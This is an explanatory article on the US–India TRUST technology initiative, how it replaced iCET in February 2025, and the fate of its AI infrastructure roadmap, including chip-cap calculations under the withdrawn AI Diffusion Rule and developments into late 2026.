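# TRUST: the US–India technology initiative that replaced iCET in February 2025

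## What iCET was and what it had achieved by January 2025

TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology, is a US–India programme of cooperation on technologies such as AI, semiconductors, energy and space. President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced it at the White House on 13 February 2025. It replaced the US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology, or iCET, which began under President Joe Biden. Rudra Chaudhuri, a former director of the think tank Carnegie India who has followed both programmes closely, wrote in *What is the India–United States TRUST Initiative?* (2025) that the officials who drafted TRUST had clearly spent time filling the gaps in iCET.

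### Origin and leadership

Biden and Modi announced iCET in Tokyo on 24 May 2022, at the time of a summit of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia). The White House's *Readout of President Biden's Meeting with Prime Minister Modi of India* (2022) covered iCET in one bullet point, which named the two countries' National Security Councils as its leaders. The Prime Minister's Office of India listed the initiative's fields as AI, quantum computing, 5G and 6G, biotechnology, space and semiconductors.

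iCET began work on 31 January 2023, when the two countries' national security advisors, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, led its first meeting in Washington. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), the heads of NASA, the US National Science Foundation and the Indian Space Research Organisation attended, along with senior officials responsible for commerce, defence and telecommunications. The two sides planned to meet again in New Delhi later that year. Sullivan's and Doval's deputies held a review there in December 2023, but the two advisors did not chair a second meeting until June 2024.

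iCET was never a treaty or a single bargain. Chaudhuri (2023), in *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?*, counted eight to ten streams of cooperation, each with its own deals to strike. Journalists kept asking him what "the deal" was. They had in mind the civil nuclear agreement of 2008, which was one long negotiation with one result, or the Defence Technology and Trade Initiative of 2012, which dealt only with defence. Because iCET had no such single goal, the only fair way to judge it is project by project.

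Neither government explained in its Tokyo readout why security advisors should run a technology programme when both countries have trade and science ministries. Sullivan's remarks suggest that he saw technology as a means to something larger. Before the launch, he called iCET a platform for "strategic convergence and policy alignment", as quoted in *One Year of India – US iCET* (Ahuja, 2024). Doval spoke in similar terms to an industry roundtable in June 2024, according to the Confederation of Indian Industry's *US-India must remain at the forefront of technology*.

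There was also a practical reason: a joint project needs permission from many separate agencies, and someone has to bring them together. Chaudhuri thought the two security councils had the standing to do that, though they could not "own" the results, since ministries would have to change their rules and companies would have to invest. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, told Desai in *Handing Over the iCET Baton* that government was the easiest part of the two systems to match up, because the US president's executive office corresponds to the Indian prime minister's office and the advisors could take charge on each side.

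### Why technology trade needed the two governments

An American company needs the US government's permission to build jet engines with an Indian partner. Export controls, the government rules on which technologies companies may sell abroad, to whom and under what conditions, cover information as well as goods. Sood gave the example of the sonobuoy, a floating sensor that navies drop into the sea to detect submarines. An American firm that makes sonobuoys in India has to share sensitive know-how with its partner. The US government can license such transfers case by case or grant a country a broad exemption. Sood believed that Australia and Britain had broad exemptions under AUKUS, their submarine pact with the United States. In January 2025 it was still undecided whether India would get one.

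India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and stood outside the international groups that coordinate export controls. The two governments set up a High Technology Cooperation Group in 2002 to work on the resulting obstacles to technology trade, signed the nuclear agreement in 2008 and eased restrictions on some strategic trade in 2018. Sood presented iCET as the next of these steps.

Competition with China was the other motive. In his farewell speech in Delhi, *Remarks of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2025) spoke of countries that had lost access to critical minerals and of companies struggling against Chinese industrial policy in chips and clean energy. Critical minerals, such as lithium, cobalt and rare earths, are those that advanced industry needs and that few countries supply or process. Both governments were already subsidising production at home, the United States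 through its CHIPS and Science Act and India through its Semiconductor Mission, and they wanted to coordinate the two programmes. *US-India partnership targets arms and AI to compete with China* predicted that progress would be difficult, citing American limits on military technology transfer, visa restrictions and India's long dependence on Russian weapons.

### Semiconductors, defence and space

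Chaudhuri judged in 2025 that iCET had worked better in semiconductors, defence and space, and in creating a formal dialogue on export controls. In each area, some agreements were finished and other projects were still under discussion when Biden left office.

The biggest semiconductor investment came early, in June 2023, when the American chipmaker Micron announced that it would put up to $825 million into a plant in India. Indian government support brought the total to $2.75 billion, according to the White House's *Joint Statement from the United States and India* (2023). The plant would assemble and test chips, which are the later and less demanding stages of chipmaking.

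In September 2024, the White House announced a more unusual project, a fabrication plant in India for infrared, gallium nitride and silicon carbide chips. These chips are used in sensors, communications equipment and power electronics, including military ones. The partners were two Indian firms, Bharat Semi and 3rdiTech, and the US Space Force, a branch of the American military, which served as technology partner. In the same document, the White House welcomed a research and development centre that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries was creating in Kolkata. The fabrication plant had still not been established by 6 January 2025, when the White House published its last progress report on iCET. The progress reported on the plant was a favourable review of export licences and of an agreement on technical assistance.

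In defence, the jet engine project moved quickly at first and then slowed. By January 2023 General Electric had applied to make engines jointly with India, and Washington promised a fast review. By June that year the company had signed a memorandum with Hindustan Aeronautics Limited, the Indian aircraft maker, to manufacture its F414 engine in India for a new version of the country's Light Combat Aircraft. A year later the White House noted "progress in negotiations", and in January 2025, with the two companies still in talks, it noted "continued progress in the discussions".

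India's purchase of 31 MQ-9B drones from the American firm General Atomics got further. It was still a plan in June 2023, and the White House welcomed the acquisition in January 2025. The two governments also concluded a Security of Supply Arrangement in 2024, which makes it easier for each to obtain defence goods from the other. Progress on other projects was less certain. Sullivan told his Delhi audience that the administration had approved proposals to let India produce Stryker combat vehicles, but the stocktaking of the same day listed only "the possible co-production of land warfare systems". The sonobuoy project between Ultra Maritime and Bharat Dynamics was also still under discussion.

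The two countries reached their space agreements on or close to schedule, but their joint launches were late. India signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for civilian space exploration, and the two space agencies completed a framework for human spaceflight. In 2023 they aimed to send an Indian astronaut to the International Space Station on a joint mission in 2024, and to launch NISAR, a jointly built radar satellite that maps the Earth's surface, the same year. Both were still pending in January 2025, when the White House expected them that spring.

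### INDUS-X

INDUS-X, the India-U.S. Defense Acceleration Ecosystem, grew out of a promise in January 2023 to build an "innovation bridge" between the two countries' defence start-ups. The governments launched it that June as a network of start-ups, established companies, universities, investors and think tanks.

INDUS-X works mainly through joint challenges. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and India's Defence Innovation Organisation set a military problem together, companies from both countries propose solutions, and each government pays its own winners. The first challenges concerned undersea communications and maritime surveillance. Ten companies won up to $1.2 million in total, according to the White House's *The United States and India Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024). A third challenge, on tracking objects in low Earth orbit, followed in September 2024. INDUS-X also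 held summits, the third of them at Stanford University, and set up a consortium called INDUSWERX to help young companies get access to test ranges and certification facilities in both countries.

Those are small sums by the standards of defence procurement. Sood's account of the two research systems helps explain why the governments began there. India spends about $17 billion a year on research and development, nearly 80 per cent of it from the state. The United States spends about $800 billion, three-quarters of it private. American companies own most of the technology India wants. Washington cannot order them to share it, but it can help start-ups find partners, money and a first military customer.

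### The export-control dialogue

The two governments opened a Strategic Trade Dialogue in June 2023 to deal with licensing obstacles one by one. It gave officials a regular place to raise such cases, but for a long time it had few visible results. After the iCET meeting of June 2024, the White House still referred to "outstanding barriers", and in September Biden and Modi told their officials to "redouble efforts".

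Two results came in the administration's final weeks. Biden signed an update to American policy under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international arrangement to limit the spread of missiles. Space rockets and missiles share much of their technology, so the old policy had also held back commercial space projects. Sullivan then announced in Delhi that the United States was "finalizing the necessary steps" to lift restrictions on India's leading nuclear bodies. Desai's sources expected the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre to be among them. The next administration would have to complete those steps, and India had its own obstacle to remove, a law on liability for nuclear accidents. World Nuclear News' *USA to end restrictions on India's nuclear entities* shows how slowly nuclear cooperation had usually moved. India had earmarked a site for six American-designed reactors by 2016, and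 the contracts were still not final in January 2025.

The White House also promised in January 2023, June 2023 and June 2024 to work with Congress to lower barriers to exporting high-performance computers and source code to India. The item does not appear in the January 2025 list, and no result was reported.

Carnegie India's *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* (2024) makes a broader case for the programme, arguing that particular projects pushed the Indian government to deregulate and that iCET changed how American officials handle export controls. That may well be right, though Carnegie India is close to the subject, since it co-hosts a yearly technology summit with India's foreign ministry.

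On critical minerals, iCET mostly produced agreements rather than projects. India joined the US-led Minerals Security Partnership in 2023, and the two governments had signed a memorandum on critical minerals by the final stocktaking. In June 2024 they had also talked about investing together in a lithium project in South America and a rare earths deposit in Africa, but neither appears in the January 2025 list.

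### AI, biotechnology and quantum technology

Chaudhuri said iCET did less in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, and the official record supports this. In September 2024, Biden and Modi applauded iCET's success in space, semiconductors and telecommunications, and promised more regular meetings to "improve the momentum" in AI, quantum, biotechnology and clean energy.

The quantum work consisted largely of a coordination body that had met twice, small research grants, a workshop at the University of California, Los Angeles, and visits by Indian specialists to American laboratories. In biotechnology there were a joint call for research proposals and the "Bio-5", a consortium with South Korea, Japan and Europe that aims to reduce dependence on single suppliers of drug ingredients. In AI there were research awards and some company projects, including an agreement to run IBM's watsonx software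 on India's Airawat supercomputer. In the June 2024 fact sheet's section on quantum technology, AI and high-performance computing, the only item that mentioned AI was a grant competition.

The language on AI was more ambitious. At the launch in January 2023, the two governments said they would help develop "common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI" and keep them in line with democratic values. The fullest statement came that June, when Biden and Modi acknowledged "profound opportunities and significant risks" in AI and committed to collaborating on "trustworthy and responsible AI, including generative AI". They also promised to act against discrimination and bias. The January 2025 stocktaking kept a version of this, "safe, secure, and trustworthy development of AI", but put it in the same item as cooperation on AI for national security. An earlier item set out a plan for a framework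 between the governments to promote investment in AI and align "protections around the diffusion of AI technology". No common standard or benchmark appeared among the results.

### The position in January 2025

Sood read Sullivan's visit to Delhi on 6 January as an attempt to register some last achievements and lay out next steps for Trump's team. He thought the programme would lose momentum unless each sector had specific projects with deadlines. Sullivan said that, besides building technologies together, the two countries had to agree on who else could have them, which meant aligning their export-control systems and reviewing investment in sensitive sectors. He said they also had to work out rules for AI.

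Later that month the Biden administration settled part of that question on its own. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced AI chips and put India in the second tier, with a limit on the computing power it could import. The rule was global and mainly targeted China. According to Chaudhuri, India's advocates inside the White House had fought India's placement and lost. He wrote that Indians now found themselves "on the back of coach", having understood iCET as a route to preferential treatment.

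## The February 2025 joint statement and what it changed

Trump and Modi set out TRUST in a joint statement of about 3,000 words, published on Modi's website as *India - U.S. Joint Statement* (2025). The statement opens with a wider framework called COMPACT, short for Catalyzing Opportunities for Military Partnership, Accelerated Commerce & Technology. Six sections follow, on defence, trade and investment, energy security, technology and innovation, multilateral cooperation, and ties between the two peoples. TRUST is in the technology section, so it is part of COMPACT. iCET had grouped defence projects, chips, space and AI under one heading, but the statement spreads them across several.

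The statement does not mention iCET, and the claim that TRUST replaced it comes from other sources. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser wrote on its page *US - India TRUST Initiative (formerly iCET)* that the two leaders had announced iCET's "replacement" with a broader framework. The press described the change in similar terms. The Wire, an Indian news site, noted that iCET was "entirely missing" and discussed TRUST under the heading "A new avatar for iCET?"

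### What the two leaders committed to

The stated purpose of TRUST is for governments, universities and companies to work together to "promote application of critical and emerging technologies" in defence, AI, semiconductors, quantum technology, biotechnology, energy and space. They are also to favour "verified technology vendors" and protect sensitive technologies, a point that Chaudhuri called key to American officials.

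Only two commitments are explicitly labelled as part of TRUST. One is the U.S.-India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure, the "central pillar" of the initiative, due by the end of 2025. The other is a promise to build "trusted and resilient supply chains" for semiconductors, critical minerals, advanced materials and pharmaceuticals. For medicines, the leaders planned to encourage investment in Indian capacity, including some in the United States, to make active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give drugs their effect.

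The Strategic Mineral Recovery initiative, which comes just after the supply-chain promise, is a programme to recover lithium, cobalt, rare earths and other critical minerals from heavy industries such as aluminium, coal mining, and oil and gas. The same section includes INDUS Innovation, a "new innovation bridge" for space, energy and other emerging technologies. Trump and Modi modelled it on the Biden-era INDUS-X, which they also kept. They did not expressly make it part of TRUST, though the Principal Scientific Adviser's office counts it as a component.

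The Autonomous Systems Industry Alliance (ASIA) is in the joint statement's defence section, so progress on it formally counts towards COMPACT rather than TRUST, although defence is also the first field listed under TRUST. ASIA is meant to expand industry partnerships and production in the Indo-Pacific. Alongside it, the leaders welcomed a partnership between the American company Anduril Industries and India's Mahindra Group on maritime systems and defences against drones, and another between L3Harris and Bharat Electronics on towed arrays.

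The defence section is also the more specific of the two. It includes plans to buy and co-produce Javelin anti-tank missiles and Stryker combat vehicles in India, and to complete the purchase of six more P-8I patrol aircraft. The United States announced a review of its policy on releasing fifth-generation fighters to India. Both governments promised to review their rules on arms transfers. Chaudhuri linked this promise to INDUS Innovation, but in the statement it concerns the trade and repair of defence equipment.

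Chaudhuri noted that the statement uses the phrase "this year" five times, and took this as a sign of how much delivery mattered. Three of the uses concern defence, one is in the general promise of results under COMPACT, and one is about an undersea cable that Meta planned to start building. None is in the technology section, though that section does include a deadline for the AI roadmap, an INDUS-X summit expected in 2025 and two space missions carried over from iCET. Trump and Modi set no date or budget for INDUS Innovation, mineral recovery or the medicines plan.

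### The AI passage

The roadmap is meant to identify constraints on "financing, building, powering, and connecting" large-scale US-origin AI infrastructure in India, meaning data centres and computing systems built on American chips and technology, and to include milestones and future actions. Trump and Modi committed to writing this plan with private industry, but not to a number of chips, an amount of computing power or any change in export controls for AI. The joint statement does not mention the AI Diffusion Rule, which had capped India's imports of computing power a month earlier.

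The two governments also agreed to work together on next-generation data centres, on "access to compute and processors for AI", and on models and applications for "solving societal challenges". They would reduce regulatory barriers and address the "protections and controls" that the technology needs. "Protections" here means keeping the technology secure. The passage does not mention the safety of AI systems, their risks, discrimination or common standards, all of which Biden and Modi had taken up in 2023.

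*TRUST replaces ICET* (2025), Prashant Jha's report for the Hindustan Times, described AI governance as "a core focus" of iCET and contrasted it with the Trump administration's view of AI as an opportunity. The contrast fits the initiatives' language but is weaker for their work, because iCET's promises on AI standards had produced no results and its last plans already covered AI investment and technology protection. Trump's officials dropped the wording about responsible AI and made infrastructure investment the main item.

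Officials from both countries told Chaudhuri that the AI segment was one of the easier parts to negotiate, which is not very surprising because it contains no quantities.

### iCET and TRUST compared

The table compares iCET, up to the White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025), with TRUST as the joint statement presents it.

| | iCET, to January 2025 | TRUST, February 2025 |
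| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Promises on standards and trustworthy AI; research awards; a planned investment framework | Roadmap for US-origin AI infrastructure; nothing on AI safety |
| Critical minerals | Minerals Security Partnership; a memorandum | The same partnership, plus the Strategic Mineral Recovery initiative |
| Medicines | Bio-5 consortium with South Korea, Japan and Europe | Investment in Indian production of drug ingredients, including in the US |
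| Defence | Jet engines, drones and INDUS-X within the programme | Listed as a field, but arms projects and ASIA are in a separate section |
| China | A motive that US officials acknowledged | Not named |
| Deadlines | Target dates for some projects, such as space missions | End of 2025 for the AI roadmap; none for minerals or medicines |
| Leadership | The two national security advisors | Nobody named in the statement; the advisors, according to the Indian government |

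The Principal Scientific Adviser's office claims more change from iCET to TRUST than this record supports. It presents critical minerals, biotechnology, energy and space as new domains, but the Indian government listed biotechnology and space as iCET fields in May 2022, and The Wire's description of iCET includes critical minerals and clean energy. The office's page also lists AI, semiconductors and quantum computing as "new domains", although the same page describes them as iCET's core. The new element on minerals is the recovery programme.

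The Wire listed health projects from the last Biden–Modi statement, of September 2024, that were absent from the 2025 statement. They included a dialogue on cancer research, a framework on drug policy, a $50 million American loan to an Indian vaccine maker and the Bio-5 consortium. The Wire saw no sign that the Trump administration wanted to continue them. But Bio-5's aim of securing drug supplies survived in the 2025 statement, now as a matter of investment between the two countries. According to Chaudhuri, American officials wanted to depend less on China for the most important drug ingredients and to attract Indian drug companies to the United States. In April 2025 the two sides were still discussing whether there was a business case for either.

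The Wire's account of what disappeared holds up well on energy and climate. In 2024 Biden and Modi had released a separate plan for clean energy supply chains, intended to unlock $1 billion in multilateral finance. The 2025 statement has a long section on energy, but it covers oil, gas and nuclear power. The statement does not mention clean energy, climate change or the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, the regional economic grouping that Biden launched in 2022 and Trump had promised to leave.

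Semiconductors had been one of iCET's strongest fields, but the joint statement covers them in little detail. Trump and Modi named chips as a supply chain to strengthen and a subject for joint research, but mentioned no plant, company or investment. They also did not mention the military chip factory that the White House had announced five months earlier. Quantum technology appears once, in the list of fields.

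### Old spirit or new ambition?

Jha's report, headlined "New brand, old spirit", said TRUST rested on the same spirit of trust as iCET and called this "the true achievement". The Wire also found the aim of TRUST "strikingly similar" to iCET's, though it focused more on what was missing. Many of the details support the comparison. The two governments had already been working under Biden on the radar satellite NISAR, the Indian astronaut's flight to the space station, the Stryker vehicles and INDUS-X. The promise that officials would "redouble efforts" on export controls also repeats a phrase from September 2024.

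Officials gave Chaudhuri a more excited account. One told him soon after the summit that "the Trump team went much further than we expected", and American officials kept saying "We want things done". Chaudhuri told Jha that the White House wanted to go further in critical minerals, supply chains and "even in areas such as quantum", where little had happened under Biden.

These were early impressions, some of them from people close to the negotiations, and Chaudhuri did not say which passages had surprised the official. The text is only partly as ambitious as they suggested. It goes well beyond iCET on AI infrastructure and adds a minerals programme, but it mentions quantum technology only once, which is hardly a step forward. Jha's reading fits most of TRUST better, with AI the main exception.

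### China and the trade agreement

Chaudhuri wrote that China had given Biden-era officials a reason to work overtime on jet engines, chip plants and drones, and that Indians had taken some comfort from that. He found the China argument "muted" in TRUST. Apart from the effort to secure medicine supplies, American officials took care to present the initiative as strictly bilateral. He thought it lacked an explanation of where India stood in the White House's strategy.

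The joint statement never names China. The closest it comes is a pledge to counter "unfair practices in export controls by third parties" that exploit their hold on critical supply chains. The Principal Scientific Adviser's office, however, wrote openly of reducing reliance on Chinese drug ingredients and strategic minerals.

Despite the public silence, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), in recommendations on TRUST published in April 2025, described an administration that was "keen to decouple from Chinese supply chains", including in semiconductors, and that would welcome production leaving China whether it went to the United States or to a friendly country like India. Carnegie recommended that India concentrate on older types of chip, where Chinese producers were gaining market share quickly. Later American policy made Carnegie's view of the administration harder to rely on. By October 2026,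 Lalwani (2026) had written in *As Rubio Lands in India, the U.S.-India Relationship Is Stronger* that Washington's courtship of China had revived Indian fears of a world run by two powers.

Trade was the more immediate problem. In the statement, Trump and Modi planned to negotiate the first part of a trade agreement by the autumn of 2025 and aimed for $500 billion in annual trade by 2030. The text does not make TRUST conditional on that agreement, but Chaudhuri reported that Indian officials had come to see the whole statement as depending on it "in large part". He wrote that the White House was treating trade and changes to India's nuclear laws, including the one on liability for accidents, as tests of the wider programme. Insiders told him that other work could go ahead in parallel, but that these issues would "ultimately shade all else".

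A June 2025 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) drew a similar contrast. In the trade talks, the United States wanted concessions first and would turn to larger ambitions afterwards, "unlike the TRUST framework". If Chaudhuri's sources were right, TRUST always depended on the trade talks, which have taken far longer than planned. In October 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that a trade deal was "very close", according to The New Indian Express' *Energy, defence on table as Rubio meets Jaishankar amid US-India strains* (2026). The two sides were still trying to close it on 6 December, when Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, arrived in New Delhi, IANS reported in *Top US economic diplomat Helberg in New Delhi* (2026).

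### Who runs TRUST

The joint statement does not put anyone in charge of TRUST. The two countries' national security advisors had led iCET from the start, and the first plan was to keep that arrangement. Laskar's *US NSA May Visit India Between April 21 And 23* (2025) reported in March that Mike Waltz, then Trump's national security advisor, would probably travel to India to discuss the initiative with his counterpart, Ajit Doval. Chaudhuri had expected TRUST's formal launch to take place during the American advisor's visit, but the trip did not happen.

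He also reported some discussion of letting the deputy national security advisors lead TRUST, which he thought would be a mistake. The initiative needed cooperation from fragmented bureaucracies in both countries. If the national security advisors themselves were in charge, officials would know that the president and the prime minister backed it. He urged the two advisors to meet soon and launch the programme with companies, universities and think tanks.

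An undated page from the office of India's Principal Scientific Adviser says the national security advisors of both countries jointly steer TRUST. That may be formally correct, but for much of 2025 the American side had fewer people to follow up on licences and arrange meetings. The Carnegie Endowment's June analysis named the US National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, as the body leading implementation and referred to its "reported depletion". ORF America's *How to Rebuild the U.S.-India Relationship Through TRUST*, written about six months after the summit, said the council and the State Department had both eliminated the technology offices responsible, and that TRUST had "withered".

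TRUST returned to the advisors' agenda on 24 May 2026, when Rubio, then both Secretary of State and national security advisor, met Doval in New Delhi. The Indian foreign ministry said their talks covered defence, security and strategic technology, "including the TRUST initiative", according to The Tribune's *US State Secy Rubio meets NSA Doval*. News On AIR's *NSA Doval, US Secretary of State Rubio discuss defence, security* (2026) gave the same account and called them the two national security advisors. Neither report mentions a decision on TRUST.

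The State Department was also involved. In late June, during a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI and semiconductor supply chains, Helberg told the news agency ANI that his talks with Indian officials had covered "the trust initiative". He gave no details in the remarks, which appeared in India Gazette's *US-India ties single-most consequential bilateral relationship*.

On 14 October 2026, the Hindustan Times' *Ahead of Marco Rubio's India visit, US National Security Council* (2026) reported that a team from the council was likely to visit India "to revive tech ties". The word "revive" suggests that the May meeting had not restored much momentum. Two days later, Lalwani described the White House delegation's trip as upcoming, but he relied on the Hindustan Times report, so his article does not confirm it independently. He also questioned the timing, because the administration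 had just begun a crackdown on Indian technology firms over alleged visa abuse.

It is unclear whether the team made the trip, and no results from it are publicly known. Rubio arrived in Mumbai on 20 October for a three-day visit. After meeting India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, he said they had discussed energy security and defence cooperation.

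## The AI infrastructure roadmap, 2025 to 2026

The AI infrastructure roadmap is the only commitment explicitly made under TRUST that came with a deadline, the end of 2025. Under the joint statement, it was to set milestones and cover constraints on financing, building, powering and connecting US-origin AI infrastructure in India. As of December 2026, neither government appears to have published it.

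*100 Days of TRUST and Trump* (Chaudhuri, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) reported that work on the roadmap was under way before Vice President JD Vance visited India in April 2025. It also reported a "firm belief" that the roadmap had to be clear by the last quarter of the year, when Trump was expected in India for a Quad summit.

### What the April 2025 meeting recommended

The best public guide to what the roadmap might have said is a meeting that Carnegie India held on 10 April 2025, during its technology summit. Officials from both countries took part, along with companies, lawyers and researchers. The meeting's recommendations, published in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025), did not bind either government.

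The participants wanted India to simplify the financial requirements for setting up data centres, and they wanted public banks to help pay for high-end graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. They hoped for American public money from the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad, and from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. A venture capital network between the two countries would add private money. The published list includes no cost estimates.

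The obstacles to building were mostly Indian rules. Companies complained about taxes, slow approvals, telecom licensing, restrictions on moving data across borders, and cybersecurity rules that can require multiple incident reports. The main recommendation was a single office to clear data-centre and energy investments. Slow approvals were still a problem in 2026, according to *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, an undated comment by Dhruva Jaishankar and Jeffrey Bean for the think tank ORF America. They wrote that import licences and certifications could take four or five months, a long time in a field where companies replace their chips regularly.

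Power received the most detailed treatment. Data-centre operators wanted cheap, reliable and renewable electricity, but they faced poor distribution, little variety in supply and caps on how much green energy they could use. Some participants suggested small modular nuclear reactors. These would cost a lot and take six or seven years, so they could not help soon. The recommendations were more immediate:

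- develop zones with stable transmission, and explore sources such as geothermal energy
- open diplomatic channels for reforming electricity regulation
- connect American natural gas suppliers with Indian customers
- encourage Bharat Heavy Electricals, a state-owned manufacturer, to make transformers, which were in short supply
- identify trusted suppliers of power equipment, as India already did in telecoms

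Connecting the data centres received the least attention. Participants mentioned damage to undersea cables in the Indo-Pacific, but the list contains no recommendation on cables. That was a significant gap, because Jaishankar and Bean say undersea cable approvals can take up to eight months, on top of initial project approvals that can take years.

Participants at the meeting also wanted the two governments to endorse open-weight models, which developers can download and adapt, and to keep them free of export controls. Company representatives objected to draft Indian rules that would require some data to stay in the country.

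### The AI Diffusion Rule and its cap

The AI Diffusion Rule, an American constraint, was the first item on the meeting's list. Participants accepted the rule's aims of stopping chip smuggling and keeping the training of advanced AI out of adversaries' reach, but they wanted Washington to consider a country's population, use of AI and friendliness to the United States.

The rule left 18 close allies unrestricted and almost entirely barred China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every country in between got the same basic allowance, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) put it. India, the world's most populous country, was in this middle tier.

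The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets the allowance of computing power at 790,000,000 units of "total processing performance" per country for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Officials would normally approve exports up to that total and refuse them beyond it. A government that gave Washington assurances about its own controls could have its allowance doubled.

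A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, calculates this for Nvidia's H100. The chip performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so each one uses 15,840 units of the allowance. The allowance therefore covers about 49,900 H100s, which is where the familiar figure of 50,000 chips comes from.

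Newer chips are faster, so each uses more of the allowance. An executive at an American semiconductor company said at the April meeting that the limit would be about 17,000 next-generation chips. The table compares that estimate with the rule, using speeds for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Units per chip | Chips within the cap |
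| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 990 | 15,840 | about 49,900 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 21,900 |
| Blackwell chip in the GB200 system | 2,500 | 40,000 | 19,750 |
| Chip implied by the executive's estimate | about 2,900 | about 46,500 | 17,000 |

The executive was right that the number would fall, but 17,000 is a little low for these two chips. It would fit a chip nearly three times as powerful as the H100, and 17,000 of those would provide the same computing power as 50,000 H100s. The difficulty for India was that its demand for computing power was growing while the allowance was fixed.

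MP-IDSA raised a different doubt about the number. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high for calculations that skip unnecessary data, and at that speed the cap would cover only about 25,000 H100s. The US government's figures suggest that it used the slower speed. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the exemption for small orders at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. The rule sets that exemption at 26,900,000 units, which comes to 1,698 H100s at the slower speed and about 850 at the faster one.

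The cap also excluded chips for approved data-centre operators, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published by BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that wrote the rule. American companies with this status could place up to 7 per cent of their worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, which the White House thought would often mean hundreds of thousands of chips. An Indian company could apply for a separate national approval for up to 320,000 chips over two years.

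The 7 per cent limit would therefore have mattered more to companies such as Google and Microsoft than the national cap of 50,000 chips. The executive warned that the limit could affect the plans of firms already large in India. The national cap was less pressing at first. In February 2025 MP-IDSA judged that most middle-tier countries needed fewer chips than they were allowed, and India's own goal was a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs.

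### The rule's withdrawal and the controls that remain

The cap never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

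The withdrawal met the April meeting's main request, but it is hard to credit TRUST with it, because the decision applied to every country and American companies had their own reasons to want it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, nevertheless presented it in New Delhi as a benefit to India, saying the old rule had put partners "like India, in a supposed second tier" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

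Without the rule, India comes under the American chip controls of 2022 and 2023, which mainly target China. These controls exempt countries with India's trade status, so an ordinary sale of AI chips to an Indian company should not need an American licence, but a sale to a Chinese company's Indian subsidiary would. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has completed the replacement rule it promised in 2025. Jaishankar and Bean did not list an American chip cap among the obstacles they saw in 2026, and the only licensing delays they described were in India's approvals.

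Their concern about the United States was access to AI models. India had been among the first countries to receive wider access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Later the same month, the White House used export controls to block all foreign access to the company's new Mythos and Fable models. Jaishankar and Bean thought this raised doubts about relying on the United States. The exemption recommended by the April meeting would not have helped, because it covered only open-weight models.

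### The 2025 dispute and the missed deadline

Relations between the two governments worsened soon after the April meeting. India and Pakistan fought a brief conflict in May 2025. Trump repeatedly said that he had ended it, which Modi's government denied. In August the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of that as a penalty for buying Russian oil. In *India and the United States*, Raja Mohan (2026) wrote that the tariffs damaged political goodwill and that Trump's intervention revived an Indian suspicion, dating from the 1970s, that Washington favours Pakistan.

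The trade agreement also missed its autumn 2025 target, and the two sides still had no final deal in November 2026.

The trade dispute may well have contributed to the missing roadmap, but the evidence shows only that the two coincided. Insiders had warned in spring 2025 that trade would overshadow everything else, yet the published accounts do not blame the dispute for the roadmap's absence. Raja Mohan argues that technology cooperation was the one thing that kept its momentum through 2025, and Jaishankar and Bean also describe it as advancing despite friction elsewhere. The White House had lost much of the staff responsible for TRUST, and the Quad summit for which insiders wanted the roadmap did not take place in 2025. Either could also explain why the roadmap is missing.

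India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser does not say that the roadmap was completed. On its page, as stored in September 2026, it still says that milestones "were expected by end 2025". Jaishankar and Bean also mention a commitment to develop a roadmap, but not a finished one. A web search for the roadmap's title found no published text, though it did not cover news archives. The governments may have prepared a version and kept it private.

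Two think-tank documents are easy to confuse with the official government roadmap. Chaudhuri and Mohanty's account of the April meeting is subtitled "A Policy Roadmap for Accelerating AI Infrastructure". ORF America's *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, written with the American group SCSP, also makes recommendations on AI cooperation.

### Pax Silica

The two governments signed other agreements. On 20 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition launched two months earlier. The Wire listed nine other signatories: Australia, Britain, Greece, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The coalition's stated aims are to secure technology supply chains, explore joint investment and "reduce coercive dependencies".

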